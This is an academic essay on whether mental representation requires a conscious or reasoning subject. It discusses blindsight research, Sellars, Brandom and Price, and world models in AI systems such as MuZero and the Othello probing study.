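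DF's case suggests that a state can guide the hand to match the slant of a slot when the person has no conscious perception of the slant. Such a state has an accuracy condition, since if it were twenty degrees off, the card would hit the edge of the slot. DF was still conscious of something in front of her, so her case does not involve vision without any experience.

### Whether blindsight is dim sight

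Phillips argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that people with blindsight consciously see what they respond to, but that their vision is so poor and strange that they are reluctant to call it seeing. He uses signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people make decisions from noisy evidence.

Suppose that a faint light produces a signal in someone's visual system with an average strength of 1.5. Without the light, the average is 0, and in both cases the strength varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. A cautious person might say "I see it" only when the signal is stronger than 3. They will then report the light on only about 7 per cent of the occasions when it is there. Now suppose that the light comes on during one of two intervals, and the person has to say which. They can choose the interval with the stronger signal, however weak it is.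 The difference between the two signals is 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the chance of being right is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{1.5}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.86,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The same signal makes the person look almost blind in one test and quite good in the other. They needn't have a second, unconscious kind of vision.

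GY sets a very cautious threshold when he answers yes or no, and almost none when he chooses between intervals. His reports also depend on the question. Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth flashed a bright white stimulus at many positions on his blind side. He hardly ever pressed a button when told to press it if he *saw* something, but he responded across large parts of the blind area when told to press it if he was *aware* of something. In another experiment, GY knew where a black disc would appear. At one position, he detected it 98 per cent of the time and reported awareness on 65 per cent of trials.

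Giving patients more possible answers has a similar effect. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, tested a woman who denied all awareness when she could only say yes or no. When she rated her experience on a four-point scale from "no experience" to "clear experience", her success in the tasks correlated with vague but conscious vision. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, compared the two kinds of report in another patient, SL. Some answers she had called guesses turned out to be accompanied by weak experiences.

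Phillips also thinks that people exaggerate what blindsight can do. GY could tell a red patch from a blue one 92 per cent of the time. When he closed his eyes and opened them after the patch had appeared, he scored 48 per cent, no better than guessing. He seems to have noticed how much the patch's sudden appearance stood out, not its colour. He has compared his experience of movement to "a black shadow moving on a black background". In *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis* (2021), Phillips further claims that psychologists should assume perception is conscious until they have good evidence that it isn't.

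### The case for unconscious vision

Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, think there is such evidence. Navindra Persaud and colleagues showed GY weaker stimuli on his good side, so that he was equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials on the good side and 3 per cent on the blind side. General caution would not explain the difference, because he was just as willing to bet money on his blind-side answers. But his bets on that side were less closely related to whether his answers were right. He seemed to know that he usually did well there, but not whether he had done well on a given trial.

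Phillips answers that equal accuracy doesn't imply equal experience. A colour-blind driver can use the position of the lamp to tell whether a traffic light means stop as accurately as other drivers, without seeing what they see. GY's experiences on the blind side may be so unlike ordinary vision that he applies a stricter standard to them. Michel and Lau find this ad hoc unless Phillips can say what else is different about those experiences.

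They also argue that a vague sense of something can't explain how a patient knows what is there. This is a good objection if the task has many possible answers, but a vague feeling might be enough when there are only two. GY, for example, once said he told red from green because red gave him a stronger feeling. The evidence from SL also supports Phillips less than it seems to. Michel and Lau point out that she performed at chance in four of the five tasks yet reported awareness more than half of the time, so her awareness often didn't help her do the tasks.

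Sensitivity is the distance between the average signals with and without the light, and caution alone should not change it. But Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found that two monkeys with damage on one side were more sensitive when they had to choose a location than when they had to indicate whether anything was there. There was no such difference on the undamaged side. Researchers had already found the same pattern in GY for stationary stimuli. Phillips replies that a person whose threshold varies from trial to trial will appear less sensitive in yes-or-no tests. Michel and Lau ask why GY's threshold should vary for stationary stimuli but not for moving ones, and suggest the difference arises because he is conscious only of the movement.

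The most recent studies have not settled the matter. *Functional blindsight and its diagnosis* (2024) describes JK, whose remaining conscious experiences interfere with his movements instead of helping them. This counts against the view that conscious vision guides everything such patients do, but JK is an unusual case, with no detectable damage to the primary visual cortex. *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* (December 2025) tested eight patients with blindness caused by brain damage. All eight at least occasionally reported vision or other sensations on the blind side, four of them on more than a tenth of trials. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, a review from March 2026, notes that blindsight seems to disappear when patients use graded scales, but does not rule out unconscious perception.

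In April 2026, *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision* reported a version of blindsight in mice with damage to both the primary visual cortex and a part of the thalamus that connects to it. Suppressing the hippocampus, an area better known for its role in memory, had a similar effect. Because mice can't report what they see, the experimenters had to infer a loss of consciousness from the similarity to human blindsight, and Phillips denies that human blindsight involves such a loss.

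So blindsight is weaker evidence for unconscious pictures than textbooks suggest. But Phillips limits his argument to deliberate choices, such as "left" or "right". It doesn't cover reflexes or the automatic control of movements already under way, which may include how DF turned the card. Even if he is right about everything GY reports, it doesn't follow that people are conscious of every state that guides their movements.

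### From patients to things that were never conscious

If TN had no experience of the boxes he walked around, then a state that he could not bring to consciousness correctly located a box. This would count against the strict version of the requirement but not the loose version, since TN is a conscious person. Fodor and Lepore note that all the unconscious states in ordinary cognitive science likewise belong to creatures that are conscious at least from time to time. They find it plausible that there could be no "intentional zombies", creatures whose states are about things but who are never conscious, but they add that nobody has explained why there couldn't be.

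Bourget gives a reason to think that a conscious owner matters. He argues that the low-level systems that guide our movements don't seem to represent anything when we imagine them outside the organisms they belong to. But taking such a system out of the body also disconnects it from the senses and limbs it works with, and that might be why it doesn't seem to represent anything. A fairer test would keep the senses and movements and remove only the consciousness.

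If engineers copied whatever steered TN around the boxes into a walking robot with cameras for eyes, and the copy registered a box half a metre too far to the left, the robot would walk into the box, as TN would have done. TN's consciousness of other things, such as the sound of his own footsteps, doesn't help determine where his steering system registers the box. It may help make the system's state *his*. Kirk Ludwig has argued that nothing determines whose state an unconscious state is unless it can produce conscious states in someone. That may be true of people's beliefs, but an ant's record of the way home steers only that ant's legs, and this seems to be all the ownership that such a picture requires.

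The loose version also has an odd consequence for machines. Suppose two robots have the same floor plan and behave the same way, but one feels a faint warmth while its battery charges and is never conscious of anything else. If a picture needs only an owner who is sometimes conscious, that robot's plan could be a picture of the room and the other's could not, even though the warmth has nothing to do with the room. Horgan and Tienson avoid this result because they require a suitable connection between an unconscious state and conscious ones. They must then explain which connections are suitable, and their explanation has to include the states that guide people's feet without counting the robot's warmth as suitably connected to its floor plan.

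The case for requiring a conscious subject is stronger for artificial systems that work with language. People with conscious thoughts wrote the text from which a language model learned and interpret the text it produces, so its inner states may have only derived content, like the lines on a paper map. This is a reasonable suspicion about a system whose only contact with Lisbon is through what people have written about it. It is less convincing for a robot that builds its plan from its own sensors and corrects the plan when it hits a chair. For that robot, the case for requiring consciousness depends on the general claim that no causal relation, function or use could be enough for original content.

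Most defenders of phenomenal intentionality apply their theory only to states that actually exist, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can allow that content without consciousness is possible. The plans of real robots are among the states that exist, so the theory still implies that those plans have no original content. But the claim that being a picture *by its nature* involves a conscious subject is stronger, and it needs an argument that doesn't start from human experience alone.

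## Whether a picture needs a thinker who can give reasons

Even if something can have a picture of the world without feeling anything, it might still have to think. Sellars held that thinking requires the ability to check one's own thoughts against "standards of correctness, of relevance, of evidence". An ant has a record of its distance from the nest, but it can't ask whether the record is right.

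Sellars also thought that this ability could not have arrived one thought at a time. To check a thought, a person needs other thoughts that count for or against it. Someone whose only thought was that it is raining would have nothing to check it against, so they could not yet think even that. Sellars therefore described the beginning of human thinking as a jump. But he added that the gap between people and their ancestors is irreducible only in the manifest image, and that it is reducible in the scientific image, in a sense he said needs careful analysis. So biologists might explain how brains came to support reasoning, even if nobody can say in everyday terms what a creature partway to reasoning would think.

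### The space of reasons and the parrot

Suppose someone says that the bakery is shut. We can explain the remark by its causes, such as light from a sign on the door reaching the speaker's eyes. We can also explain it by the speaker's reasons, which are that the sign reads "closed" and that such signs are usually right. The second explanation places the remark in what Sellars called the space of reasons, where claims support, follow from and rule out one another. When someone makes a claim, other people can ask what supports it, and the speaker may have to withdraw it. A thermometer's reading can give a person a reason to wear a coat, but we don't hold the thermometer answerable for the reading in this way.

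Brandom, in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, illustrates the difference with a parrot trained to say "That's red" when it sees red things. The parrot may be as reliable as a person, but it doesn't treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", as following from "That's scarlet" or as implying "That's coloured". Brandom concludes that it lacks the concept of red, and that it sorts things into red and not red only in the way a piece of iron sorts its surroundings, by rusting in some and not in others.

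Brandom agrees that the parrot lacks awareness, but he thinks saying so is uninformative until we know what this awareness would be. He takes it to be practical mastery of inferences. On his account, someone grasps a concept if they can tell what follows from applying it and what would justify applying it. Nobody can have only one concept, since a concept's inferences lead to other concepts. Feeling something would not help the parrot either, because, as Brandom reads Sellars, the difference between a device that merely responds and an animal that also feels makes no essential difference to knowledge. Someone who holds this view can accept every criticism of requiring a conscious subject and still exclude the ant.

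John McDowell draws a similar line in *Mind and World* (1994), using a contrast from the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer. Other animals live in an environment, but people also have a world in view. An animal's life consists in dealing with the problems and opportunities that arise from its needs. A fox can use a gap in a hedge to get to the hens. A farmer can also wonder who cut the gap, even if the answer won't affect what the farmer does. Gadamer's word for an environment was *Umwelt*, which von Uexküll also used for the tick's world.

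McDowell allows that animals perceive features of their surroundings. They even seem to take in more than they need at the time, since Tolman's rats learned something about a maze before there was any food in it. But the rats could not ask whether what they had learned was right, so the contrast between an environment and a world seems to depend on the ability to reason.

### Standards that the owner cannot apply

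These ideas suggest an argument that only a reasoner's states can be true or false:

1. A state can be true or false only if there is a standard of correctness for it.
2. A standard applies to a state only if the state's owner can hold the state to it.
3. Only a thinker who can give and ask for reasons can do that.

Brandom doesn't go this far. In *Articulating Reasons*, he says he concentrates on conceptual content at the expense of "other sorts of contentfulness". He begins with what separates concept users from other creatures, whereas Dretske, Fodor and Millikan begin with what the two share. He admits that each strategy has its own danger, and that his may not adequately account for the similarities.

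The premise that truth needs a standard is plausible, since a correlation can't be mistaken if nothing counts as violating it. Maps can be mistaken too, though Paul Churchland held something like the view that only sentences meet standards of truth, while maps are just more or less good. According to Sachs, he thought that the thinking of our pre-human ancestors had its own norms, which we understand better by thinking of useful maps than of true or false sentences. But if an ant's record puts the nest fifteen metres away and the nest is ten metres away, the record is wrong, even though its error is a matter of degree.

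The premise that the owner must be able to hold a state to the standard is less plausible. Suppose someone blocks a passage in a rat's maze. The rat runs into the new wall a few times, the connection between its cells for the places on either side weakens, and it starts to take another route. The feedback has changed the rat's map, which now matches the maze. Now suppose the passage is open, but the rat keeps bumping into another rat in the dark. The connection weakens in the same way, and the rat takes a long, unnecessary detour. The rat can't tell the two cases apart, but the change corrected its map in the first and made it wrong in the second, because the passage was blocked only in the first.

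A defender of the premise could say that we are applying the standard here, and that the rat's brain merely changes. Wittgenstein's argument against a private language gives this some support. He imagined someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain private sensation occurs. Because nobody else can check the entries, whatever seems right to the diarist will be right, so "S" has no correct use. Fenoglio (2026) concludes from this in *Asymmetric Communication* that correctness depends on criteria people can check within a shared practice.

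That argument may work for the diary, but anyone with a tape measure can check the ant's record against the position of the nest, as the experimenters who put ants on stilts did. The ant took no part in the checking, yet it was already searching in the wrong place when they measured. Millikan can explain why the record is *for* getting home by saying that nature has its own norms, which don't depend on society or reasoning. Sachs reports that Millikan counts this view among her main departures from Sellars.

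The rat can't reason about whether to correct its map, and that is an important limitation. A person who bumped into something in the dark could wonder whether it was a wall, and could leave their map alone until they had found out. Reasoning helps people improve their pictures by letting them decide which corrections to accept, but it doesn't follow that they had no pictures before they could reason.

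### Birds, chimpanzees and the line around reasoners

The remaining premise is that only creatures that can give and ask for reasons can hold their own states to a standard. This claim is partly empirical. In *A Sellarsian Argument for Nonlinguistic Conceptual Capabilities*, Nelson tests it by Sellars' own criteria, asking which tasks an animal could solve with a map alone and which require it to grasp an abstract relation.

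The evidence comes from Smirnova and colleagues' experiments with crows and amazon parrots. The birds first learned to match a sample card to another with the same colour, shape or number of items. They then chose correctly 82 per cent of the time when tested on size, which they hadn't been trained to match. Nelson thinks a map could explain this, because a bird only has to look for a card that shares a feature with the sample.

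The next task was harder. If the sample card shows a cross and a square, the correct match might be a card with a triangle and a circle, and the wrong one a card with two triangles. The sample and the correct card share no shapes and are alike only in that each has two *different* shapes. The birds had no training on this task either, and they chose correctly 73 per cent of the time.

Nelson argues that no map could represent sameness. Things are the same or different only in some respect. The cards in a deck, for example, are all the same in that they are cards, but all different in that no two have the same face. A map that used the spacing between its marks to represent sameness could not also use it to represent distance. Nelson considers it a plausible conjecture that every way of mapping sameness would similarly prevent the map from representing something else.

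It doesn't seem to hold for every map. The large type that marks Chicago as a big city doesn't change the distances on the map, and a bird's brain might similarly have a spare feature that marks a pair of shapes as mixed or matching. The birds' success is impressive, but it isn't decisive evidence that they have concepts.

Nelson's evidence from chimpanzees bears more directly on whether an animal can hold its own states to a standard. Sellars imagined a tie shop that has just installed electric light, which makes blue ties look green. People in the shop learn to say that a tie *looks* green without committing themselves to its being green. Nelson follows interpreters who think Sellars' condition for knowledge requires only this ability to tell appearance from reality, and that a perceiver doesn't need a theory of its own reliability.

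Krachun and colleagues showed chimpanzees how certain lenses worked, then used them to make small grapes look large and large grapes look small. The chimpanzees preferred large grapes, and all of them chose the one that really was larger. They might simply have learned to avoid the magnifying lens, so the experimenters also put a large grape behind that lens and a medium one behind plain glass. All the chimpanzees passed this test too. In an earlier study without the lens demonstration, only five of fourteen passed.

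A chimpanzee that picks the smaller-looking grape seems to be using what it knows about the lens to discount how the grapes look. This is at least close to measuring a state by a standard, though the chimpanzee cannot ask anyone for a reason. The ant has nothing comparable. If Nelson is right, some animals without language count as reasoners, but ants, frogs and robot vacuums still do not. Whether their states can be wrong depends on the earlier premise that a standard applies to a state only if the state's owner can apply it.

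### Price's two kinds of representation

Huw Price thinks people who argue about representation are often talking about two different things. In *Two Readings of Representationalism*, he describes a puzzle book in which a child has to put stickers, such as a koala or the Sydney Opera House, on the matching outlines in a picture. Philosophers often think of true statements as the stickers and facts as the outlines. They then run into trouble with statements such as "Torture is indefensible", because the world as natural science describes it seems to have no matching outline. Some philosophers look for a hidden match, some say there are facts beyond those science describes, and some deny that the statement is really true.

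Price suggests that the game is a bad model of language. He borrows Brandom's view that what all statements have in common is that each is a move in giving and asking for reasons. "Torture is indefensible" counts as a statement on this view, since people argue for it and draw conclusions from it.

Price calls anything with an inferential role an i-representation, where "i" stands for "inferential" and "internal". An e-representation is a state that varies systematically with something in the surroundings, and the "e" stands for "environmental" and "external". Nelson gives fuel gauges and cognitive maps as examples. The parrot's "That's red" is an e-representation but not an i-representation, and a statement about torture may be the reverse. A person's remark that the sofa is by the door is probably both. Sachs explains that on Price's view every kind of statement has an inferential role,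 but some kinds track the surroundings much more than others.

This lets both sides be right. Brandom can say that an ant's record doesn't represent anything the way claims do, because the ant can't use it as a premise or defend it, and Millikan can still say that it represents the distance to the nest. They disagree only if they assume that there is just one kind of representation, which must have both features to be genuine.

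A critic could object that we wanted to know whether the ant's record is a *genuine* picture, and Price tells us only that the word has two uses. I think this is unfair in the ant's case. Once we know that the record can match the distance, be wrong about it and explain where the ant searches, it is hard to see what further fact would make it genuine. But the critic is right that covariation alone doesn't establish that the record can be wrong, so Price's division needs something like Millikan's functions to explain error in e-representations. Sachs similarly complains that Price doesn't engage enough with the sciences of thought and behaviour.

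Critics also doubt that the two kinds are as separate as Price makes them. Allan Gibbard holds that in the vocabulary of natural science, though not in ethics, a word's standing for something is the same as its tracking that thing. Price (2023), in *Gibbard on Quasi-realism and Global Expressivism*, finds the argument unconvincing. Still, one attraction of Gibbard's view is that it explains why a person who says "the sofa is by the door" and a robot with a mark for the sofa seem to be right or wrong about the same thing.

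Other objections concern Price's larger project. Simpson (2023), in *Should expressivists go global?*, argues that Price fails to show that philosophers who deny that moral statements represent the world must say the same of all statements. Kalpokas (2014) thinks the difficulty of finding a place for moral facts is a real problem about what exists, and that a different account of language can't remove it. But someone can accept both objections and still apply Price's distinction to ants and parrots.

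### The parrot's opposite

A language model that has learned only from text is almost the reverse of Brandom's parrot. It can infer "red" from "scarlet" and "coloured" from "red", and it can object when someone describes the same patch as red and green all over, but it has never responded to anything red. Philosophers who exclude the parrot because it can't draw inferences therefore need another reason to exclude the model, and those who credit the ant with a picture because of its contact with the world may doubt that the model has one.

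Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Brandom's theory suits language models well. A model can go from "this is an apple" to "this is a fruit" without a rule of logic that says all apples are fruit, because it has picked up the inference from how people use the words. But they think the model's contact with the world is too weak for representation. If someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-coloured", the model would probably come to treat apples as rainbow-coloured. They describe language models with McDowell's phrase "frictionless spinning in a void".

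I think the apple example shows less than this. Experimenters also gave ants false records by gluing stilts to their legs, and nobody concluded that an ant's record has nothing to do with distance. Interference can make a state wrong only if the state is about something. People who had seen apples wrote much of what the model learned about them, so the model has a connection to apples, though an indirect and easily corrupted one. Arai and Tsugawa also limit their argument to models trained on text alone, and many current models take in images as well.

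They propose that truth for a conversational model is a matter of consensus between the model and the people who use it. They point to a common method of training, in which people compare two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. A second model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score by minimizing

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\right],$$

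where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the other answer and $r_\theta$ the score. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores two points more, this number is about 0.88, which the second model treats as the probability that a person would prefer that answer. Further training then pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. Arai and Tsugawa compare a low rating to the sanctions by which, on Brandom's account, people hold one another to norms.

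The formula doesn't refer to apples, trains or anything else the answers are about. The world affects the score only to the extent that people prefer true answers. If they preferred to hear that the four o'clock train leaves at five, the model would learn to say so. The answer would be false even though the people and the model agreed on it, and anyone who relied on it would miss the train. So consensus may explain which answers a model gives, but it is a poor account of what makes them true.

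Fenoglio's July 2026 paper also starts from Brandom but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the language model's place in the practice. Fenoglio argues that in conversations between people and language models, only people judge whether an answer is correct, only people are accountable for it, and the answer counts for something only if people take it up. A more capable language model would not change this, and neither would a richer inner model of the world, which Fenoglio calls "a representation without a practice".

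One reply is that some world models are selective in the way human understanding is. Yann LeCun's JEPA architecture predicts abstract features of a situation and discards details it can't predict. Fenoglio answers that its designers set the task, so nothing in the system determines which details it is *correct* to discard.

But an ant can be wrong about where its nest is even though natural selection, not the ant, set its task. Similarly, a robot whose model discards a glass door as unpredictable detail will hit the door even if nobody ever assesses the model. Fenoglio's three conditions fit answers in a conversation much better than they fit a floor plan, which steers a robot without anyone reading it.

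Others also appeal to commitment and accountability. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* concludes that sophisticated behaviour alone can't place a model among those who give and ask for reasons. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, points out that a model may refer to something and still make false statements about it. This fits badly with the image of spinning in a void, since a statement has to be about Lisbon to be wrong about it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are.

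Fenoglio says that no behaviour could show that a model has entered the space of reasons, because entering it means having a position among people who can hold one another to account. He or she leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position. Nelson finds views of this kind hard to accept, because they allow for "normative zombies", who would act exactly as we do but whose actions would not be subject to norms.

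Fenoglio's view is easier to accept if we think of contracts. A child can sign one just as an adult would without being bound by it, because the law gives the child a different standing. But a child's map of the garden can be just as accurate as an adult's.

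## World models in artificial systems

Engineers mostly judge a world model by how useful it is. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, defines a model's value by the quality of the decisions it enables. When engineers train a network to win games or predict the next item in a sequence, they don't reward it separately for being right about the world. If the network still develops a model that meets the requirements of matching, error, description and success, then practical training was enough to produce one. Researchers can also read and change every number inside a network, while they have no such access to an ant's brain.

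### Models that only have to give the right values

Some engineers have deliberately built models that need not resemble anything. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that learns to play games without being given the rules.

MuZero turns the current position into a list of numbers, which its designers call the hidden state. For any move it considers, it computes a new hidden state and the immediate reward. It uses each hidden state to estimate which moves are promising and who will probably win. By repeating this for many sequences of moves, it can look ahead without making moves on the real board. Training aims only to make the estimates of rewards, promising moves and results more accurate. The hidden state doesn't have to contain enough information to redraw the board, or match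 the board in any way.

MuZero matched the superhuman play of AlphaZero, an earlier program that had the rules of Go, chess and shogi built in. It also outscored the previous best program in 42 of 57 Atari video games. In Go, searching with the learned model for ten seconds per move worked as well as searching with a perfect model, though MuZero had trained on searches of about a tenth of a second.

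Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explained why such a model can be enough. To plan, a system has to work out how good each state is, given what will probably happen next. One step of this calculation is

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s, A) + \gamma\, v(S')\big].$$

Here $v$ is the current estimate of how good each state is, $A$ is the action that the policy $\pi$ picks in state $s$, $r$ is the reward, and $S'$ is the next state according to the model. The number $\gamma$ is below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if they give the same result in this calculation for every policy and value function in the set.

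Value-equivalent models can make completely different predictions about what happens. Suppose a delivery robot takes a lift that goes to the canteen half the time and to the basement the other half. Reaching the canteen is worth 10 points, the basement 0 and the library 5. A model that predicts the lift will always go to the library is wrong about every ride, but it gives the same expected value, 5, as the true model.

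If the robot gets a second job, for which the canteen and the basement are each worth 2 points and the library 9, the true model gives a value of 2 and the false one gives 9, so they are no longer equivalent. Only the true probabilities give the right values for both jobs. Grimm and colleagues proved that, in general, adding policies and value functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, and that with enough of them only the true model remains. If the rewards are known, 5 suitably different policies and 20 suitably different value functions are enough to identify the true model of an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. In simulations of perception with many tasks, creatures with more aims likewise evolved more truthful senses.

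MuZero is trained for only one aim in each game, and its models are correspondingly limited. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 copies to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the video game Breakout. The learned models were generally too inaccurate to evaluate a policy well, and became less accurate the more the policy differed from the ones that had gathered the training data. MuZero still played well because its search favours moves it already rates highly, and its model is most accurate for those moves.

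*Demystifying MuZero Planning* reports that pictures reconstructed from MuZero's hidden states matched the real positions better in board games than in Atari games. In Gomoku, a game of five in a row, the pictures blurred when the search reached impossible positions, but the value estimates stayed consistent. So some resemblance to the board can develop even though training doesn't require it.

MuZero can be wrong about how good a position is, for example when it predicts a win in a lost game. Like the creature whose senses sorted water levels into good and bad, it can be right about this without having anything inside it that corresponds to the individual pieces.

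### What an agent with many goals must have learned

If having more goals rules out false models, an agent that can achieve enough different goals should have to contain a true one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem of this kind and presents it as an answer to Brooks, who thought robots could do without central models.

Their theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can always see which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that there are at least two actions and that their effects have fixed probabilities. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities, where $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

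A goal consists of things to achieve now, next or eventually. The agent may have to achieve several in order, and a goal may offer alternatives. A maintenance robot, for instance, might have to repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or else find an engineer. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times that of the best possible agent. An investigator can then work out estimates $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

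$$\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\big(1 - P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If an outcome has a probability of 0.3, an agent at least 90 per cent as successful as the best one at goals of depth 101 gives an estimate within about 0.07 of that figure. The error shrinks as the agent manages longer goals.

The investigator gets the estimates by offering the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose that a stiff door has a 30 per cent chance of opening on each push and swings shut again each time. The robot's goal is either to go left first and then have the door open at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or to go right first and then have it open more than $k$ times. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so the best it can do is choose the likelier outcome. When $k$ is 2, "more than two" has a probability of 0.62, and a good robot goes right. When $k$ is 3, "at most three" has a probability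 of 0.65, and it goes left. Because the choice switches at three in ten, the investigator concludes that the door opens about 30 per cent of the time.

The same paper proves that some agents that pursue only immediate results can be as good as possible at getting what they want on the next step, even though nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from their choices. The tick, which responds to one cue at a time, may be such an agent.

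Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents did not meet the theorem's assumptions, because each one failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The theorem applies whatever the agent is like inside, which makes it powerful but less informative about pictures than it may seem. The agent could be a giant table that lists the best action for every history and goal. An investigator could work out the door's probability from where the entries switch from "right" to "left", but nothing in the table would have to be arranged like the building. The paper acknowledges that it proves only that a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

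No real agent could store such a table, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, as Cifuentes (2026) notes in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. An agent of limited size that does well at nearly all of these goals presumably works out its actions from something smaller. The obvious candidate is a model of the environment, though the theorem doesn't prove this last step.

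Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that can't see which state they are in. In the second case, even if every state looks the same, the choices of an agent that does well enough must depend on the true probabilities. This is because the goals concern the real states, so the agent "can achieve a goal without knowing it". In the proof, the best strategy is to make one informed choice at the start and then move at random. If the goals concerned only what the agent could observe, it wouldn't need to have learned anything about the hidden states. The theorem therefore applies to a robot's picture of a room only if the robot's success depends on the room itself and not only on its sensor readings.

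*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an inner picture, because its theorems concern an agent's memory. Suppose a robot works in two hospitals with identical entrance halls. The pharmacy is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and nobody tells the robot which hospital it is in. If it nearly always does well in both, its memory when it reaches the hall must usually differ between them. For a perfect robot, no memory state that sends it left in one hospital can occur in the other.

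The robot turns left or right because of this difference in memory. But the difference may be as small as a single switch, and Yamin and colleagues stress that it doesn't amount to a model of what the agent's actions do. By their second theorem, an investigator can decode an approximate model of the agent's immediate surroundings from the memory if it also contains enough information to predict the values of many small extra goals, each of which tests what one action would lead to.

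### Two models behind the same behaviour

An agent's behaviour can leave much about its model undetermined. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an AI system acts on a causal model of the world and correctly predicts the results of its decisions in its training environment. They then ask what an observer can conclude about its decisions in other environments.

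In the paper's example, a medical system chooses between two treatments. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure and on hidden factors such as fitness. Two causal models make the same predictions for every kind of patient the system has seen, including how often each treatment works at each level of blood pressure. Their predictions differ for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a healthy level. The table gives each treatment's chance of success.

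| Patients | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, according to both models | 2 in 5 | 3 in 5 |
| Patients on the drug, according to one model | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| Patients on the drug, according to the other | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

A system with either model would give ordinary patients the second treatment. An observer who saw only how it treated them could not tell what it would do with patients on the drug.

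An observer can sometimes use a system's past behaviour to rule out a decision in a new situation. Bellot and colleagues give a formula for when this is possible, and it is more likely if the new condition was already common in training. Observing the system in several environments narrows the possibilities further. But if the system learns only that something has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision.

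This doesn't contradict the theorem about general agents. That theorem is about recovering what follows each action in one environment, while the medical example is about what would happen if someone altered the causes at work there. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can perform perfectly on every goal in its environment without learning which of two simultaneous conditions causes the other. It would have to know more to cope with changed environments. A practical model can therefore have definite content about some matters and none about others, much as the frog's state does.

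### Inside the Othello network

To learn more about a system than they can infer from its behaviour, researchers have to examine its internal workings. A much-discussed attempt is *Emergent World Representations*, which Kenneth Li, Fernanda Viégas, Martin Wattenberg and three colleagues published in 2022. They trained a small network of the type used in language models on 20 million random games of Othello, a board game in which players capture lines of each other's discs by trapping them between their own. The network learned to predict the next move from lists of moves alone, without being given the rules or an image of a board.

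After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. To check whether it had memorized games, the researchers trained a second network after removing all games with one of the four possible opening moves. When they tested the second network on the removed games, it made errors only 0.02 per cent of the time.

The researchers then trained probes, small separate programs that predict the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The best simple probe, which takes a weighted sum of that activity, got about a fifth of the squares wrong, while a more complex probe got 1.7 per cent wrong. On a network with random, untrained connections, the complex probe got about a quarter wrong, so its accuracy on the trained network did not come from the probe alone.

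In the most important experiment, the researchers changed the network's activity until the probe read a board with one disc flipped. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when the activity was left unchanged. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach. The network couldn't have memorized the right moves for such a board, because no legal sequence of moves leads to it.

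The researchers gave the network a false record of the board, much as gluing stilts to ants gives them a false record of distance, and the network made the errors that record would predict. The internal board can therefore be wrong about the game, and it also explains why the network normally gets the moves right. But the network uses it for only one purpose, so it describes the game in roughly the same modest sense in which the ant's record describes a distance.

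The successful probe was complex, which raised doubt about whether the network had a world model, because Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's later definition requires a simple read-out. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Wattenberg found that a simple probe was enough if it tested whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. The network recorded discs this way rather than as black or white, and this representation of the board is just as accurate.

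In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) call the original experiment a landmark and mention similar evidence from chess. They also cite research that describes such models as collections of learned rules of thumb, unlike a clean human model of a game. That may well be how the network works out the board, but a record can be accurate even if it is put together clumsily, as when a shopkeeper keeps correct accounts by a dozen different methods.

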